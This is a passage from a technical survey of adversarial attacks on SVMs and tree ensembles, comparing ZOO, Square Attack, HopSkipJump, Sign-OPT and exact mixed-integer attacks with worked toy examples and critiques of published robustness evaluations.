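Square Attack also suits linear SVMs, because the best change within an L∞ budget is always at a corner of the allowed region. For the toy SVM at ε = 0.72, only one of the four corners, (1.28, 1.72), changes the label, and the random search will find it. But with 100 features, Square Attack would need about 900 queries on average to get every direction right by changing one feature at a time, while ZOO needs 200 to estimate every slope.

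ZOO also has trouble with flat regions on an RBF kernel SVM. If the scores on both sides of the input round to the same number, the estimated slope is zero. Square Attack compares points much further apart, so it may get outside the flat region, but the scores can't guide its search if they are the same at every point it tries.

### What both attacks do on the toy forest

The toy forest gives the input (0.45, 0.25) a score of −3. The thresholds nearest this input are 0.5 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂. All three trees agree, so the other class would have probability zero and ZOO's logarithm would be infinite. Suppose the attacker uses the raw score instead.

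ZOO estimates the slope for x₁ by comparing the scores at x₁ = 0.4499 and x₁ = 0.4501. Both scores are −3, so the estimate is zero. The same happens for x₂. The distance term is also at its minimum, so ZOO never moves the input, even though moving it to (0.51, 0.31) would change the label.

Square Attack can find this point at ε = 0.06. In the worst case, it starts at (0.39, 0.19), where the score is still −3. If it then sets x₁ to 0.51, tree 1 changes its vote and the score rises to −1, so the attack keeps the change. Setting x₂ to 0.31 then raises the score to +1. If each query tries one random feature in one random direction, reaching the point from this start takes an average of six queries after the first.

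*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) explains that gradient estimation and random search both depend on the difference f(x + μu) − f(x), where u is a direction and μ is the size of the change. ZOO divides this difference by μ to get a slope, while Square Attack's random search only checks whether it is negative. A small μ makes the slope more accurate on a smooth model, but on a forest μ has to be large enough to cross a threshold.

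Finite differences can therefore work on trees if they are wide enough. With h = 0.1, ZOO would compare x₁ = 0.35 with x₁ = 0.55, find scores of −3 and −1, and estimate a slope of 10. It would get the same estimate for x₂, and a step of 0.06 in both features would change the label.

In a tutorial, RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research institute, trained XGBoost on breast cancer measurements and attacked it with PGD, using slopes estimated from wide finite differences (width 5.0). The attack changed the model's label for 93% of test inputs, so the wide differences did give PGD useful slopes.

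However, the perturbation sizes in that tutorial are unreliable. Its code is meant to scale the budget to each feature's range, but it uses the range across all the measurements of a single sample instead. These include cell areas in the hundreds or thousands, so features with much smaller values could move far outside their normal range. An outlier detector flagged all the changed inputs, but the tutorial reports that it found no outliers because the code counts the inputs that the detector considered normal.

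Square Attack can get stuck on trees too, because it keeps only changes that improve the score. For example, suppose a single tree outputs +1 only if x₁ exceeds 0.5 and x₂ exceeds 0.3. Starting from (0.39, 0.19), raising either feature alone doesn't change the output, so Square Attack succeeds only if it raises both past their thresholds in the same step. Forests with many trees have more intermediate scores, so changing one feature more often improves the score.

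Researchers had already treated ZOO's difficulty with trees as an advantage for the defender. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the last layers of image networks with a random forest. They reported that ZOO had trouble with the hybrid and pointed out that the hybrid has no true gradient to estimate. The missing gradient would explain ZOO's trouble, but it isn't evidence of robustness. They did also test a label-only attack and a transfer attack, which don't depend on small differences in the scores.

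### The robustness index

The most direct comparison of ZOO and Square Attack on trees uses a measure that Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, introduced for neural networks. This is the robustness index, the accuracy averaged over budgets:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max

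Because the index is an average, models with different accuracy curves can have the same value. A model with perfect accuracy up to ε = 0.1 and zero accuracy beyond it has an index of about 0.33, as does a model with 33% accuracy at every budget. The index also depends on the chosen maximum budget, so figures from studies with different maximums are not comparable.

An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so an effective attack should never raise accuracy, and the index should not exceed the accuracy without an attack. In the same paper, an adversarially trained network for intrusion detection had 73% accuracy without an attack but an index of 0.92 under PGD. Either the attack moved many inputs towards the correct label or the evaluation contained an error, so 0.92 is not a valid measure of robustness.

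### Random forests and XGBoost on four security data sets

In a July 2026 follow-up, Rajhans and Khawarey extended the comparison to random forests and XGBoost. They used four data sets: phishing addresses, two collections of network traffic (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT) and one of encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). They ran ZOO and Square Attack on 300 test inputs and HopSkipJump, which sees only labels, on 120. The maximum budget was again 0.3.

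| Data set (features) | Model | Accuracy, no attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (42) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 (42) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
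| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

The last three columns give the robustness index under each attack. Square Attack was the strongest in every row, though only narrowly in some.

An evaluator who used only ZOO would also have chosen the wrong model. XGBoost looks more robust than the random forest on all four data sets under ZOO, but the random forest does better on three of them under Square Attack, by a wide margin on phishing and narrowly on the other two. On the fourth, UNSW-NB15, the random forest's accuracy fell almost to zero once ε exceeded 0.167.

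The difference between the two attacks varied very little when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the XGBoost comparison with five random seeds, which changed the training data, the model and the test inputs. On average, the index was higher under ZOO than under Square Attack by 0.575 on phishing, 0.541 on NF-ToN-IoT, 0.537 on HIKARI-2021 and 0.534 on UNSW-NB15. The standard deviations were at most 0.035.

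Giving ZOO more queries barely helped on phishing. Rajhans and Khawarey raised the share of features that ZOO sampled from 12% to 100%, and XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. In a separate test on 50 inputs, they raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, and XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920. The random forest's index fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.926 in the first test and from 0.843 to 0.820 in the second. Each of the 50 inputs accounts for 0.02 of accuracy, so the second drop amounts to about one more misclassified input. But on UNSW-NB15, sampling more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852.

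Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that ZOO's failure is intrinsic to piecewise-constant models. Their tests support a narrower conclusion, because the tests varied the number of features and steps but not the width of the finite differences. If a finite difference is too narrow to reach a threshold, repeating it won't help, but widening it might.

### How far to trust the comparison

The attacks had different query budgets. On the phishing data, ZOO had the larger budget but still did worse than Square Attack. The comparison between Square Attack and HopSkipJump is less reliable, because Rajhans and Khawarey gave HopSkipJump only eight iterations, with 20 samples for each estimate of direction, and tested it on fewer inputs. With more queries, HopSkipJump might match or beat Square Attack on some of these models.

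Their version of ZOO is also simpler than the original. It takes fixed-size steps according to the sign of each estimated slope, and omits Adam and the search for the smallest change. This hardly matters on XGBoost when the slopes are zero, because the original ZOO would not move either. On random forests, where some slopes are not zero, the original might give quite different results.

Some of the UNSW-NB15 values conflict. The random forest's index under ZOO is 0.806 in the results table but 0.949 in the discussion. The discussion also puts XGBoost's index under ZOO between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four data sets, but the table has 0.886 for UNSW-NB15. The conclusions about Square Attack don't depend on these values.

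Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that ZOO works better on random forests when there are fewer features. They cite the index's fall from 0.949 on UNSW-NB15 to 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT, which has only ten features. But the fall is much smaller if the starting point is 0.806, and the lowest index, 0.654, is on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features.

Rajhans and Khawarey also say that ZOO works better on random forests than on XGBoost because averaging many trees makes the output smoother. But a random forest is piecewise constant too, and a more likely reason is that its thresholds are closer together. Random forests often use deep trees with many splits, while boosted trees are usually shallow. ZOO's standard difference covers an interval 0.0002 wide. If a feature has 10 evenly spread thresholds per unit, this interval contains one about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 20% for 1,000 thresholds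 per unit. Rajhans and Khawarey did not count the thresholds, so this explanation is untested, but anyone with the stored trees could check it.

All of these attacks can also produce impossible inputs. Rajhans and Khawarey let each feature change independently, although in real traffic the number of packets limits the number of bytes. An attacker who has to send real traffic may therefore do worse than the table indicates. Rajhans and Khawarey also warn that the nearly perfect accuracy on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021 may come from flaws in the data, so the differences between attacks on those datasets are more informative than the absolute values.

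Whether a defence appears to help or harm a model can depend on the attack used to test it. Rajhans and Khawarey retrained XGBoost on the phishing data plus examples generated by Square Attack. Its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. An evaluator who ran only ZOO would have concluded that the retraining made the model less robust.

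## Label-only attacks: the boundary attack and HopSkipJump

Some systems return only a label. When tree 1 in the toy forest changes its vote, the score rises from −3 to −1 but the label stays −1, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot detect the change. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can flip them. Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that the model already misclassifies, however different it is from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

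### The boundary attack

Brendel and colleagues designed the first label-only attack that worked on large image classifiers. Their boundary attack is a random walk:

1. Draw random images until the model gives one of them a wrong label. To reach a chosen class, start from a real image of that class.
2. Take a random step whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original, then project the new point so that this distance stays the same.
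3. If the label is still wrong, move towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance.
4. Keep the new point if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Adjust δ and ε, and repeat from step 2 until ε is close to zero.

The attack adjusts δ based on how often the sideways step leaves the input misclassified. Near a flat boundary, about half of all short sideways steps should. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the step, and if half or more do, it lengthens it. It adjusts ε similarly, using the success rate of the inward step.

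The walk finds small changes if it runs long enough. On a handwritten-digit network, its changes had a median L2 distance of about 1.68, compared with 1.31 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.84 for DeepFool. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, its changes were about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings.

The boundary attack needed about 1.2 million predictions per image on ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed 44 forward and backward passes. In 2019, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 1.2 million predictions would have taken about 11 hours. The early steps shrink the perturbation the most, and Brendel and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants an imperceptible change can stop much sooner.

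Label-only attacks are useful against defences that hide gradients. Defensive distillation changes a network's probabilities, but its softmax temperature doesn't affect which class gets the highest probability. FGSM failed on the distilled networks that Brendel and colleagues trained, but the boundary attack still succeeded. Its changes were about 8% larger than on ordinary networks for digits and 52% larger for CIFAR-10.

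### HopSkipJump: learning from rejected points

The boundary attack discards every step that restores the original label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those failures as well, because they also show where the boundary lies. Write x for the original input, xₜ for the current point, and φ(x′) for a function that is 1 if the model misclassifies x′ and −1 otherwise. Each iteration has three steps:

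1. **Find the boundary.** Test the midpoint between the misclassified point and x, keep the half of the line where the label changes, and repeat. The result is a point xₜ just inside the wrong class.
2. **Estimate the boundary's direction.** Draw B random vectors u₁ to u_B of length 1 and query the model at a small distance δ from xₜ along each. Then compute

   v = (1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) · u_b

3. **Step into the wrong class.** Move from xₜ in the direction of v by ‖xₜ − x‖/√t, where t is the iteration number. If this restores the original label, halve the step until it doesn't.

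The sum keeps the vectors that lead into the wrong class and reverses the others. The parts parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, so v points roughly straight across it. Because xₜ lies slightly inside the wrong class, more than half of the probes may be misclassified, which adds noise. The full algorithm reduces this noise by subtracting the mean φ from each φ value.

The third step moves away from the original, but the next binary search returns along a different line and usually meets the boundary closer to x. For example, suppose the attack on the toy SVM, whose input is (2, 1), starts at (2, 5), which has the wrong label. Binary search finds the boundary at (2, 2.25), a distance of 1.25 from the input. The direction into the wrong class is (−0.6, 0.8), so a step of 1.25 leads to (1.25, 3.25). Binary search from there finds the boundary at (1.667, 2), a distance of 1.054. The next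 iteration reduces the distance to 1.018, and the exact minimum is 1.

These figures assume a perfect estimate of the direction, but real estimates are rough. With 784 features, a flat boundary and 100 probes, v would typically be about 74 degrees from the true direction. It still points more towards the wrong class than a random vector would, and the attack makes many such estimates. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright start with 100 probes and increase the number in proportion to √t.

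The L∞ version changes the step and the binary search. The step moves every feature by the same amount, using only the signs of v. The binary search then looks for the smallest limit c such that the label stays wrong after clipping every feature to within c of its original value.

The table gives median distances on neural networks, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Any wrong class counted as a success in every row except the fourth.

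| Test | Boundary attack, 1,000 queries | Boundary attack, 20,000 | HopSkipJump, 1,000 | HopSkipJump, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L2 | 6.14 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.78 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 36.86 | 2.71 | 9.75 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, L2, chosen class | 87.49 | 40.92 | 71.99 | 10.95 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.007 |

HopSkipJump's advantage over the boundary attack is largest when queries are scarce. On digits, the two attacks performed almost equally well after 20,000 queries. Targeted attacks on ImageNet were still far from finished at that point.

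HopSkipJump also performed comparably to white-box attacks on an adversarially trained network. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attacked the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues with 50,000 queries per image. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, HopSkipJump changed the label of 11.0% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 7.4% for the white-box basic iterative method.

### Sign-OPT: searching over directions

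The other common label-only method searches for a direction instead of a point. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, define g(θ) as the distance from the original x to the first wrong label in direction θ:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ has a wrong label

The lowest value of g is the length of the shortest adversarial change. The Opt attack, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, estimated the slope of g by comparing its values in two nearby directions. Each value required its own binary search, so the attack used many queries.

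In Sign-OPT, the attacker checks only whether a new direction is better than the current one, θ, which takes one query. The attacker moves the old distance g(θ) in the new direction and checks the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. Cheng and colleagues test 200 random changes of direction per iteration, give each a plus or minus sign based on the result, and add up the signed changes to decide how to turn θ.

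On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an average L2 distance of 2.99 from the original images after 30,000 queries, compared with 17.40 for the boundary attack and 16.77 for the Opt attack. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries on digits and CIFAR-10, though Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a slightly smaller change to the image.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks mostly try to reduce the number of queries. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) presents an attack that tries to make the classifier output a chosen class. Its survey of earlier work places HopSkipJump among attacks that estimate the boundary locally, Sign-OPT among those that optimise a direction, and TtBA among those that use the boundary's geometry to shorten the search.

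According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), methods that estimate the boundary's direction still need many queries, though TtBA is especially efficient among them. TtBA combines the current direction of change with the estimated direction of the boundary, and uses the boundary's curvature to detect and escape local minima. It is unclear how well this would work on a tree, whose boundary is flat except at its edges and corners.

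Two 2025 papers extend the direction-search approach. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* adds acceleration techniques from optimisation. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* uses other models to find promising directions, so the attacker needs those models as well as the target's labels.

RayS, an older attack in the same family, may suit trees better. It minimises the L∞ distance by trying directions in which every feature moves up or down by the same amount. The toy forest has four such directions. Raising both features changes the label at 0.05, which is the exact minimum. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ changes it at 0.15, and the other two directions never change it. RayS doesn't need a smooth boundary because it compares distances to the boundary, not local slopes.

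### What the convergence proofs assume

A label-only attack can run on any classifier, since all of them return labels. It nearly always returns an adversarial example because it starts with one, and Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can stop at any time and still have a wrong label. A 100% success rate is therefore uninformative about robustness unless the evaluator also reports how far the adversarial examples are from the original inputs. Even a large distance may only mean that the attack stopped making progress.

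Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that a version of HopSkipJump converges, but under conditions that the real attack never fully meets. The proof covers two-class models with L2 distance. It assumes that:

- the score that separates the classes is twice differentiable, and its gradient changes at a limited rate in the region searched;
- the gradient's length stays above some positive value everywhere on the boundary;
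- the attacker knows the true gradient and lands exactly on the boundary;
- the step at iteration t is the current distance divided by t^q, with q strictly between ½ and 1.

The published algorithm uses √t, so its q is exactly ½, just outside this range. It also estimates the gradient from labels, and a separate theorem shows that the average estimate approaches the gradient's true direction as the probes get shorter. That theorem also requires a smooth score.

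Even under these conditions, the attack is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. A linear SVM with unbounded features has only one such point, which is also the closest boundary point to the original. An SVM with an RBF kernel also has a smooth score, and it satisfies the conditions as long as the score's gradient doesn't vanish on the boundary. ReLU networks don't strictly satisfy the conditions because their scores have kinks, but HopSkipJump works well on these networks in practice.

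A smooth boundary can still have several stationary points. One example is the one-feature kernel SVM g(x) = exp(−x²) − 0.5 with the input 0.1, where DeepFool overshot to a distance of about 2.5. From a start at 3, binary search finds the boundary at 0.833, which is the minimum distance of 0.733 from the input. From a start at −3, it finds the boundary at −0.833, a distance of 0.933, and HopSkipJump stays there.

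Sign-OPT's proof has similar limits. It assumes that g is smooth, and its bound on the remaining gradient includes a term that more iterations don't reduce. This term is proportional to d/√Q, where d is the number of features and Q is the number of test directions per iteration.

### Where the toy forest traps an attack

A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces, each at a threshold of one feature. The toy forest predicts +1 if x₁ exceeds 0.6, or if x₁ exceeds 0.5 and x₂ exceeds 0.3. Its boundary runs down the line x₁ = 0.5 to the corner (0.5, 0.3), along the line x₂ = 0.3 to (0.6, 0.3), and then down the line x₁ = 0.6. The boundary point closest to the input (0.45, 0.25) is the corner (0.5, 0.3), at an L2 distance of 0.071.

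Suppose HopSkipJump starts at (0.9, 0.9), with an exact binary search and very short probes. The search first meets the boundary at (0.5, 0.322), a distance of 0.088. The face there depends only on x₁, so the attack steps to the right, and the next search ends at (0.545, 0.3), farther away at 0.108. That face depends only on x₂, so the attack steps upwards and returns to the first face at (0.5, 0.316), a distance of 0.083. It keeps alternating between the two faces and settles at the corner as its steps shrink. Since the algorithm returns its last point, not its best, an evaluator should record the smallest distance found.

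If HopSkipJump starts at (0.9, 0.2), it reaches the face x₁ = 0.6 instead. It then moves along the face to (0.6, 0.25), at a distance of 0.15, more than twice the minimum. The estimated direction there points right, so every step moves the point right and every binary search brings it back. To reach the better corner along the boundary, the attack would have to pass through (0.6, 0.3), where the distance rises to 0.158.

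The boundary attack gets stuck at the same point. A short sideways step at constant distance takes x₁ below 0.6 and restores the original label. An upward step longer than about 0.053 would reach the part of the wrong-label region above x₂ = 0.3. But when most sideways steps fail, the attack shortens them, which makes an escape less likely.

HopSkipJump could also escape if its probes reached above x₂ = 0.3, because the estimate would then tilt upwards. The published rule sets the probe length to about the current distance divided by the number of features, which is long enough with two features but would be far too short with 100.

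The L∞ version is more likely to succeed. At the face x₁ = 0.6, the gradient estimate for x₂ is close to zero, but random noise gives it a sign, and the attack then moves x₂ by a full step. From the start at (0.9, 0.2), the first such step goes upwards half of the time. An upward step leads to (0.75, 0.35), and the next binary search finds the exact L∞ minimum of 0.05.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) shows the same trap in another three-tree ensemble. A better adversarial example lies nearby, but every path to it along the boundary first moves away from the original input.

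### Tests on real tree ensembles

Label-only attacks find adversarial examples for larger ensembles. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), which introduced the Opt attack, reports fooling boosted trees with small changes to the input after about 30,000 queries.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright used HopSkipJump to attack random forests that classify handwritten digits. Their classifier first turned each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value exceeded a threshold, and then passed the result to the forest. With a threshold of 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 from the original images after 1,000 queries. But this distance is large for that classifier, since an attacker could raise all 784 pixels from 0 to 0.1 with an L2 change of only 2.8.

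A threshold of 0.5 makes the test harder, because a change of length 3 can switch on only about 36 black pixels. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the boundary attack was still at 5 after 25,000. HopSkipJump can therefore work on a forest, but without the exact minimum distances we can't tell how close it came to them.

### Restarts and the choice of starting point

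The simplest remedy for local minima is to run the attack from several starting points and keep the closest result. If the attacker starts from a random misclassified point in the toy forest, with both features between 0 and 1, HopSkipJump's first search leads to the bad face about 31% of the time. Five independent starts would all lead there about 0.3% of the time.

Sign-OPT measures the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions and starts with the one where the distance is shortest. On the toy forest, about 14% of all directions reach a wrong label within 0.15, so at least one of the 100 will almost certainly avoid the trap. Such directions may be much rarer in a large ensemble with many features.

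The number of starts also affects comparisons between attacks. Zhang and colleagues gave HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT one start each in their main tests, but gave their own tree attack 20. On boosted trees for digits, HopSkipJump's average L∞ distance was about eight times the exact minimum, and part of that gap may come from the single start. They also tried between 1 and 40 starts. More starts can find smaller changes, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of starts.

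Random noise can be a poor source of starting points because a model may give the same label to nearly all random inputs, especially if one class is rare. Real examples from other classes avoid this problem, but a single one can still lead to a poor result. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that this happened in their targeted attacks, which started from an arbitrary image of the target class. An evaluator could use several real examples, including some close to the original input.

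Binary search can add to the problem if the label changes more than once along the line. Suppose a tree gives a wrong label when a feature is between 0.50 and 0.52, or above 0.9, and the input's value is 0.45. If the attack starts from 1, the first midpoint is 0.725, which has the original label. The search then continues only between 0.725 and 1 and ends at 0.9, missing the much closer region at 0.50. Cheng and colleagues note that binary search is reliable only within a small region, and that it generally needs a finer search along the line first.

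The same applies to other attacks that use binary search, including the SHAP-guided attack of Kazoom and colleagues.

### Integer, rounded and categorical features

HopSkipJump assumes that every feature can change by any small amount. Where this is false, the attack can get stuck even on an SVM, as it does on a tree. Suppose the toy SVM rounds its inputs to whole numbers. Its straight boundary becomes a staircase with edges halfway between whole numbers. Starting from (2, 5), the attack came close to the exact minimum on the original SVM, but now binary search stops just above (2, 2.5). The attack gets stuck there because moving sideways along the edge increases the distance. It reports a distance of 1.5, although the model rounds the point to (2, 3), a change of 2. The closest whole-number example is (1, 2), at a distance of 1.41.

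Rounding only at the end can undo the attack. After one iteration on the original SVM, HopSkipJump had found the point (1.667, 2) on the boundary. This rounds to (2, 2), which has the original label.

Rounding the current point before probing doesn't help either. If the attacker rounds it to (2, 3), every probe shorter than 0.5 also rounds to (2, 3) and gets the same label. Each φ then equals the average, so subtracting the average gives an estimate of zero.

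Categories cause a further problem, because no valid value lies halfway between two network protocols. Data sets often store a category as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports values as high as 247,739 in such columns when the attack had no constraints. Versions of the boundary attack and HopSkipJump that kept the categories valid took only slightly longer to run.

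In that comparison, constrained HopSkipJump found about four times as many adversarial examples as the constrained boundary attack, but its median distance was larger. Each median covers only the inputs on which that attack succeeded, and HopSkipJump's may include harder inputs on which the boundary attack failed. The medians therefore don't show that the boundary attack finds smaller changes for the same input.

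## Attacks built for decision trees and forests

A decision tree has no gradient, but it stores every threshold at which its output can change. An attacker with white-box access can read these thresholds, while HopSkipJump has to search for them with queries. Knowing the thresholds makes the minimum adversarial distance easy to compute for a single tree. For a large ensemble, computing the exact distance can take minutes or hours per input, so researchers have built faster attacks that approximate it.

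### Single trees: changing the path or checking every leaf

In the same 2016 paper as their SVM attack, Papernot and colleagues presented what they believed was the first attack on decision trees. It redirects the input to a nearby leaf:

1. Find the leaf that the input reaches.
2. Go up to its parent node and look in the other branch for a leaf with a different label.
3. If there is none, go up another level and look again.
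4. Change the input's features so that it passes every test on the way to the new leaf.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes this attack. According to its notebook, *ART decision tree classifier attack*, the code changes only the features that fail a test and moves each one past its threshold by a default offset of 0.001. A large offset can push features outside their normal range. For example, the notebook uses an offset of 20 on digit images whose pixel values run from 0 to 16.

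The new leaf is close to the original one in the tree, but reaching it may require a large change to the input. Suppose a tree outputs +1 if x₁ exceeds 0.5. Otherwise it tests x₂, and outputs +1 if x₂ exceeds 0.9 and −1 if not. The input (0.45, 0.25) gets −1. The attack goes up one level, to the test on x₂, and raises x₂ by just over 0.65, although raising x₁ by just over 0.05 would have been enough.

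Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their decision tree algorithm does not minimise the change to the input. Its changes to handwritten digits were still small, averaging 1.05% in L1 size, compared with 11.5% for their attacks on neural networks, logistic regression and SVMs. They could not match the two sizes because the tree attack has no setting for the size of the change.

The exact method checks every leaf with a different label. Each leaf's region is a box that limits feature i to the range from aᵢ to bᵢ, and clipping the input to these ranges gives the closest point in the box:

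zᵢ = min(max(xᵢ, aᵢ), bᵢ)

The attacker computes this point for each leaf and keeps the closest one. Clipping changes each feature as little as possible, so z is the closest point in its box under all four norms. Which box is closest may depend on the norm. If z lies on an edge that belongs to the neighbouring region, the attacker has to add a tiny offset. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, so the search is very fast.

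*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on nine two-class data sets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The average L∞ distance from the path-changing attack was between 1.2 and 5 times the exact distance, with the largest gap on forest-cover data (0.254 against 0.051). White-box access does not guarantee a strong attack, since the Opt attack, which uses only predicted labels, came closer to the exact distance than the path-changing attack on eight of the nine data sets, though only slightly closer on one of them.

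A single decision tree can be very fragile. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines sets of small trees that fit the same data about equally well. On three data sets with binary features, an attacker who could flip one feature per input reduced accuracy by at least 60% for every tree but one.

### Why ensembles are harder

In an ensemble, each region of constant output comes from a combination of leaves, one per tree. Twenty trees with 32 leaves each have 32²⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Many are impossible because their leaves have contradictory conditions, such as x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ > 0.6, but too many usually remain to check one by one.

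Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The proof turns a formula with m clauses into an ensemble of m trees:

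1. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if it exceeds 0.5.
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn.
3. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. Its leaf has the value −m, and every other leaf has the value +1.

The ensemble's score is m if an input satisfies every clause, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if it violates any. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the formula, and checking a proposed input is quick.

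It can be hard to find any input that the ensemble labels differently, let alone the closest one. In practice the attacker often already has one, such as a training example from another class. Finding the closest can still be hard, because the ensemble may have an easily found region with the other label far away, while finding one near the original input requires solving a 3-SAT problem.

The proof needs trees with three levels. For trees with a single split, known as stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein give a fast exact method under an L∞ budget. Each stump depends on one feature, so the attacker can find the best value of each feature separately and add up the results. In the toy forest, which consists of stumps, take the input (0.45, 0.25) and ε = 0.06. The attacker can raise x₁ to 0.51, where trees 1 and 2 contribute +1 and −1, and x₂ to 0.31, where tree 3 contributes +1. The best total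 is +1, so the label can change. At ε = 0.04, neither feature can reach a threshold and the total stays at −3.

The method's computation grows only slightly faster than the number of stumps. On 1,990 digit images, the method took 48 milliseconds in total, compared with 14.5 seconds for a general-purpose solver.

### The mixed-integer program

For deeper trees, Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a minimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The toy forest needs three binary variables, one per threshold:

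- p₁ = 1 if x₁′ ≤ 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- p₂ = 1 if x₁′ ≤ 0.6, and 0 otherwise
- p₃ = 1 if x₂′ ≤ 0.3, and 0 otherwise

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf and 0 if not. For tree k, write uₖ for the leaf that votes −1 and vₖ for the leaf that votes +1. The program has three kinds of constraints:

- **Thresholds must agree.** Any value up to 0.5 is also below 0.6, so p₁ ≤ p₂.
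- **Leaves must match the thresholds.** Each tree has one active leaf, so uₖ + vₖ = 1 and uₖ = pₖ.
- **The label must change.** The total score Σ(vₖ − uₖ) must be at least 0. Here it equals 3 − 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃), so at most one p can be 1.

In deeper trees, an input may never reach some of the tests, so the constraint for a test below the root is looser. The leaf variables on its "true" side sum to at most p, and those on its "false" side sum to at most 1 − p.

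The objective also uses the p variables, because they determine how far each feature has to move. For the squared L2 distance from (0.45, 0.25), it is

(0.0225 − 0.02p₂ − 0.0025p₁) + 0.0025(1 − p₃)

The first bracket is 0 if x₁ stays at or below 0.5, 0.05² if it has to pass 0.5 but not 0.6, and 0.15² if it has to pass 0.6. For L0, the objective is (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₃), the number of features that have to change. For L∞, the program minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to each feature.

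Only three combinations satisfy all the constraints:

| (p₁, p₂, p₃) | Closest point | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.25) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.3) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.158 | 0.15 |

The minimum distances are therefore 0.071 for L2 and 0.05 for L∞, both at (0.5, 0.3). The L0 minimum is one changed feature, at (0.6, 0.25). The adversarial example has to lie just past these thresholds, so Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001.

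The solver avoids listing every combination of the p variables by fixing some of them, computing the smallest distance still possible, and discarding the branch if a closer solution is already known. The attacker can also add constraints that real data must satisfy. For example, if K columns encode one categorical feature, a single equation can require exactly one of them to be 1.

The running time depends heavily on the model. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model to resist L0 attacks, and for one input the solver was still running after a day. They reported the best solution found within an hour, which is an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model. Andriushchenko and Hein made the program about 100 times faster on average by checking only whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance of the input. Their largest test, on 10,000 digit images, still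 took 5.5 days.

### The best single-feature change

Kantchelian and colleagues also give a fast approximate attack for L0. It repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the other label, until the label flips.

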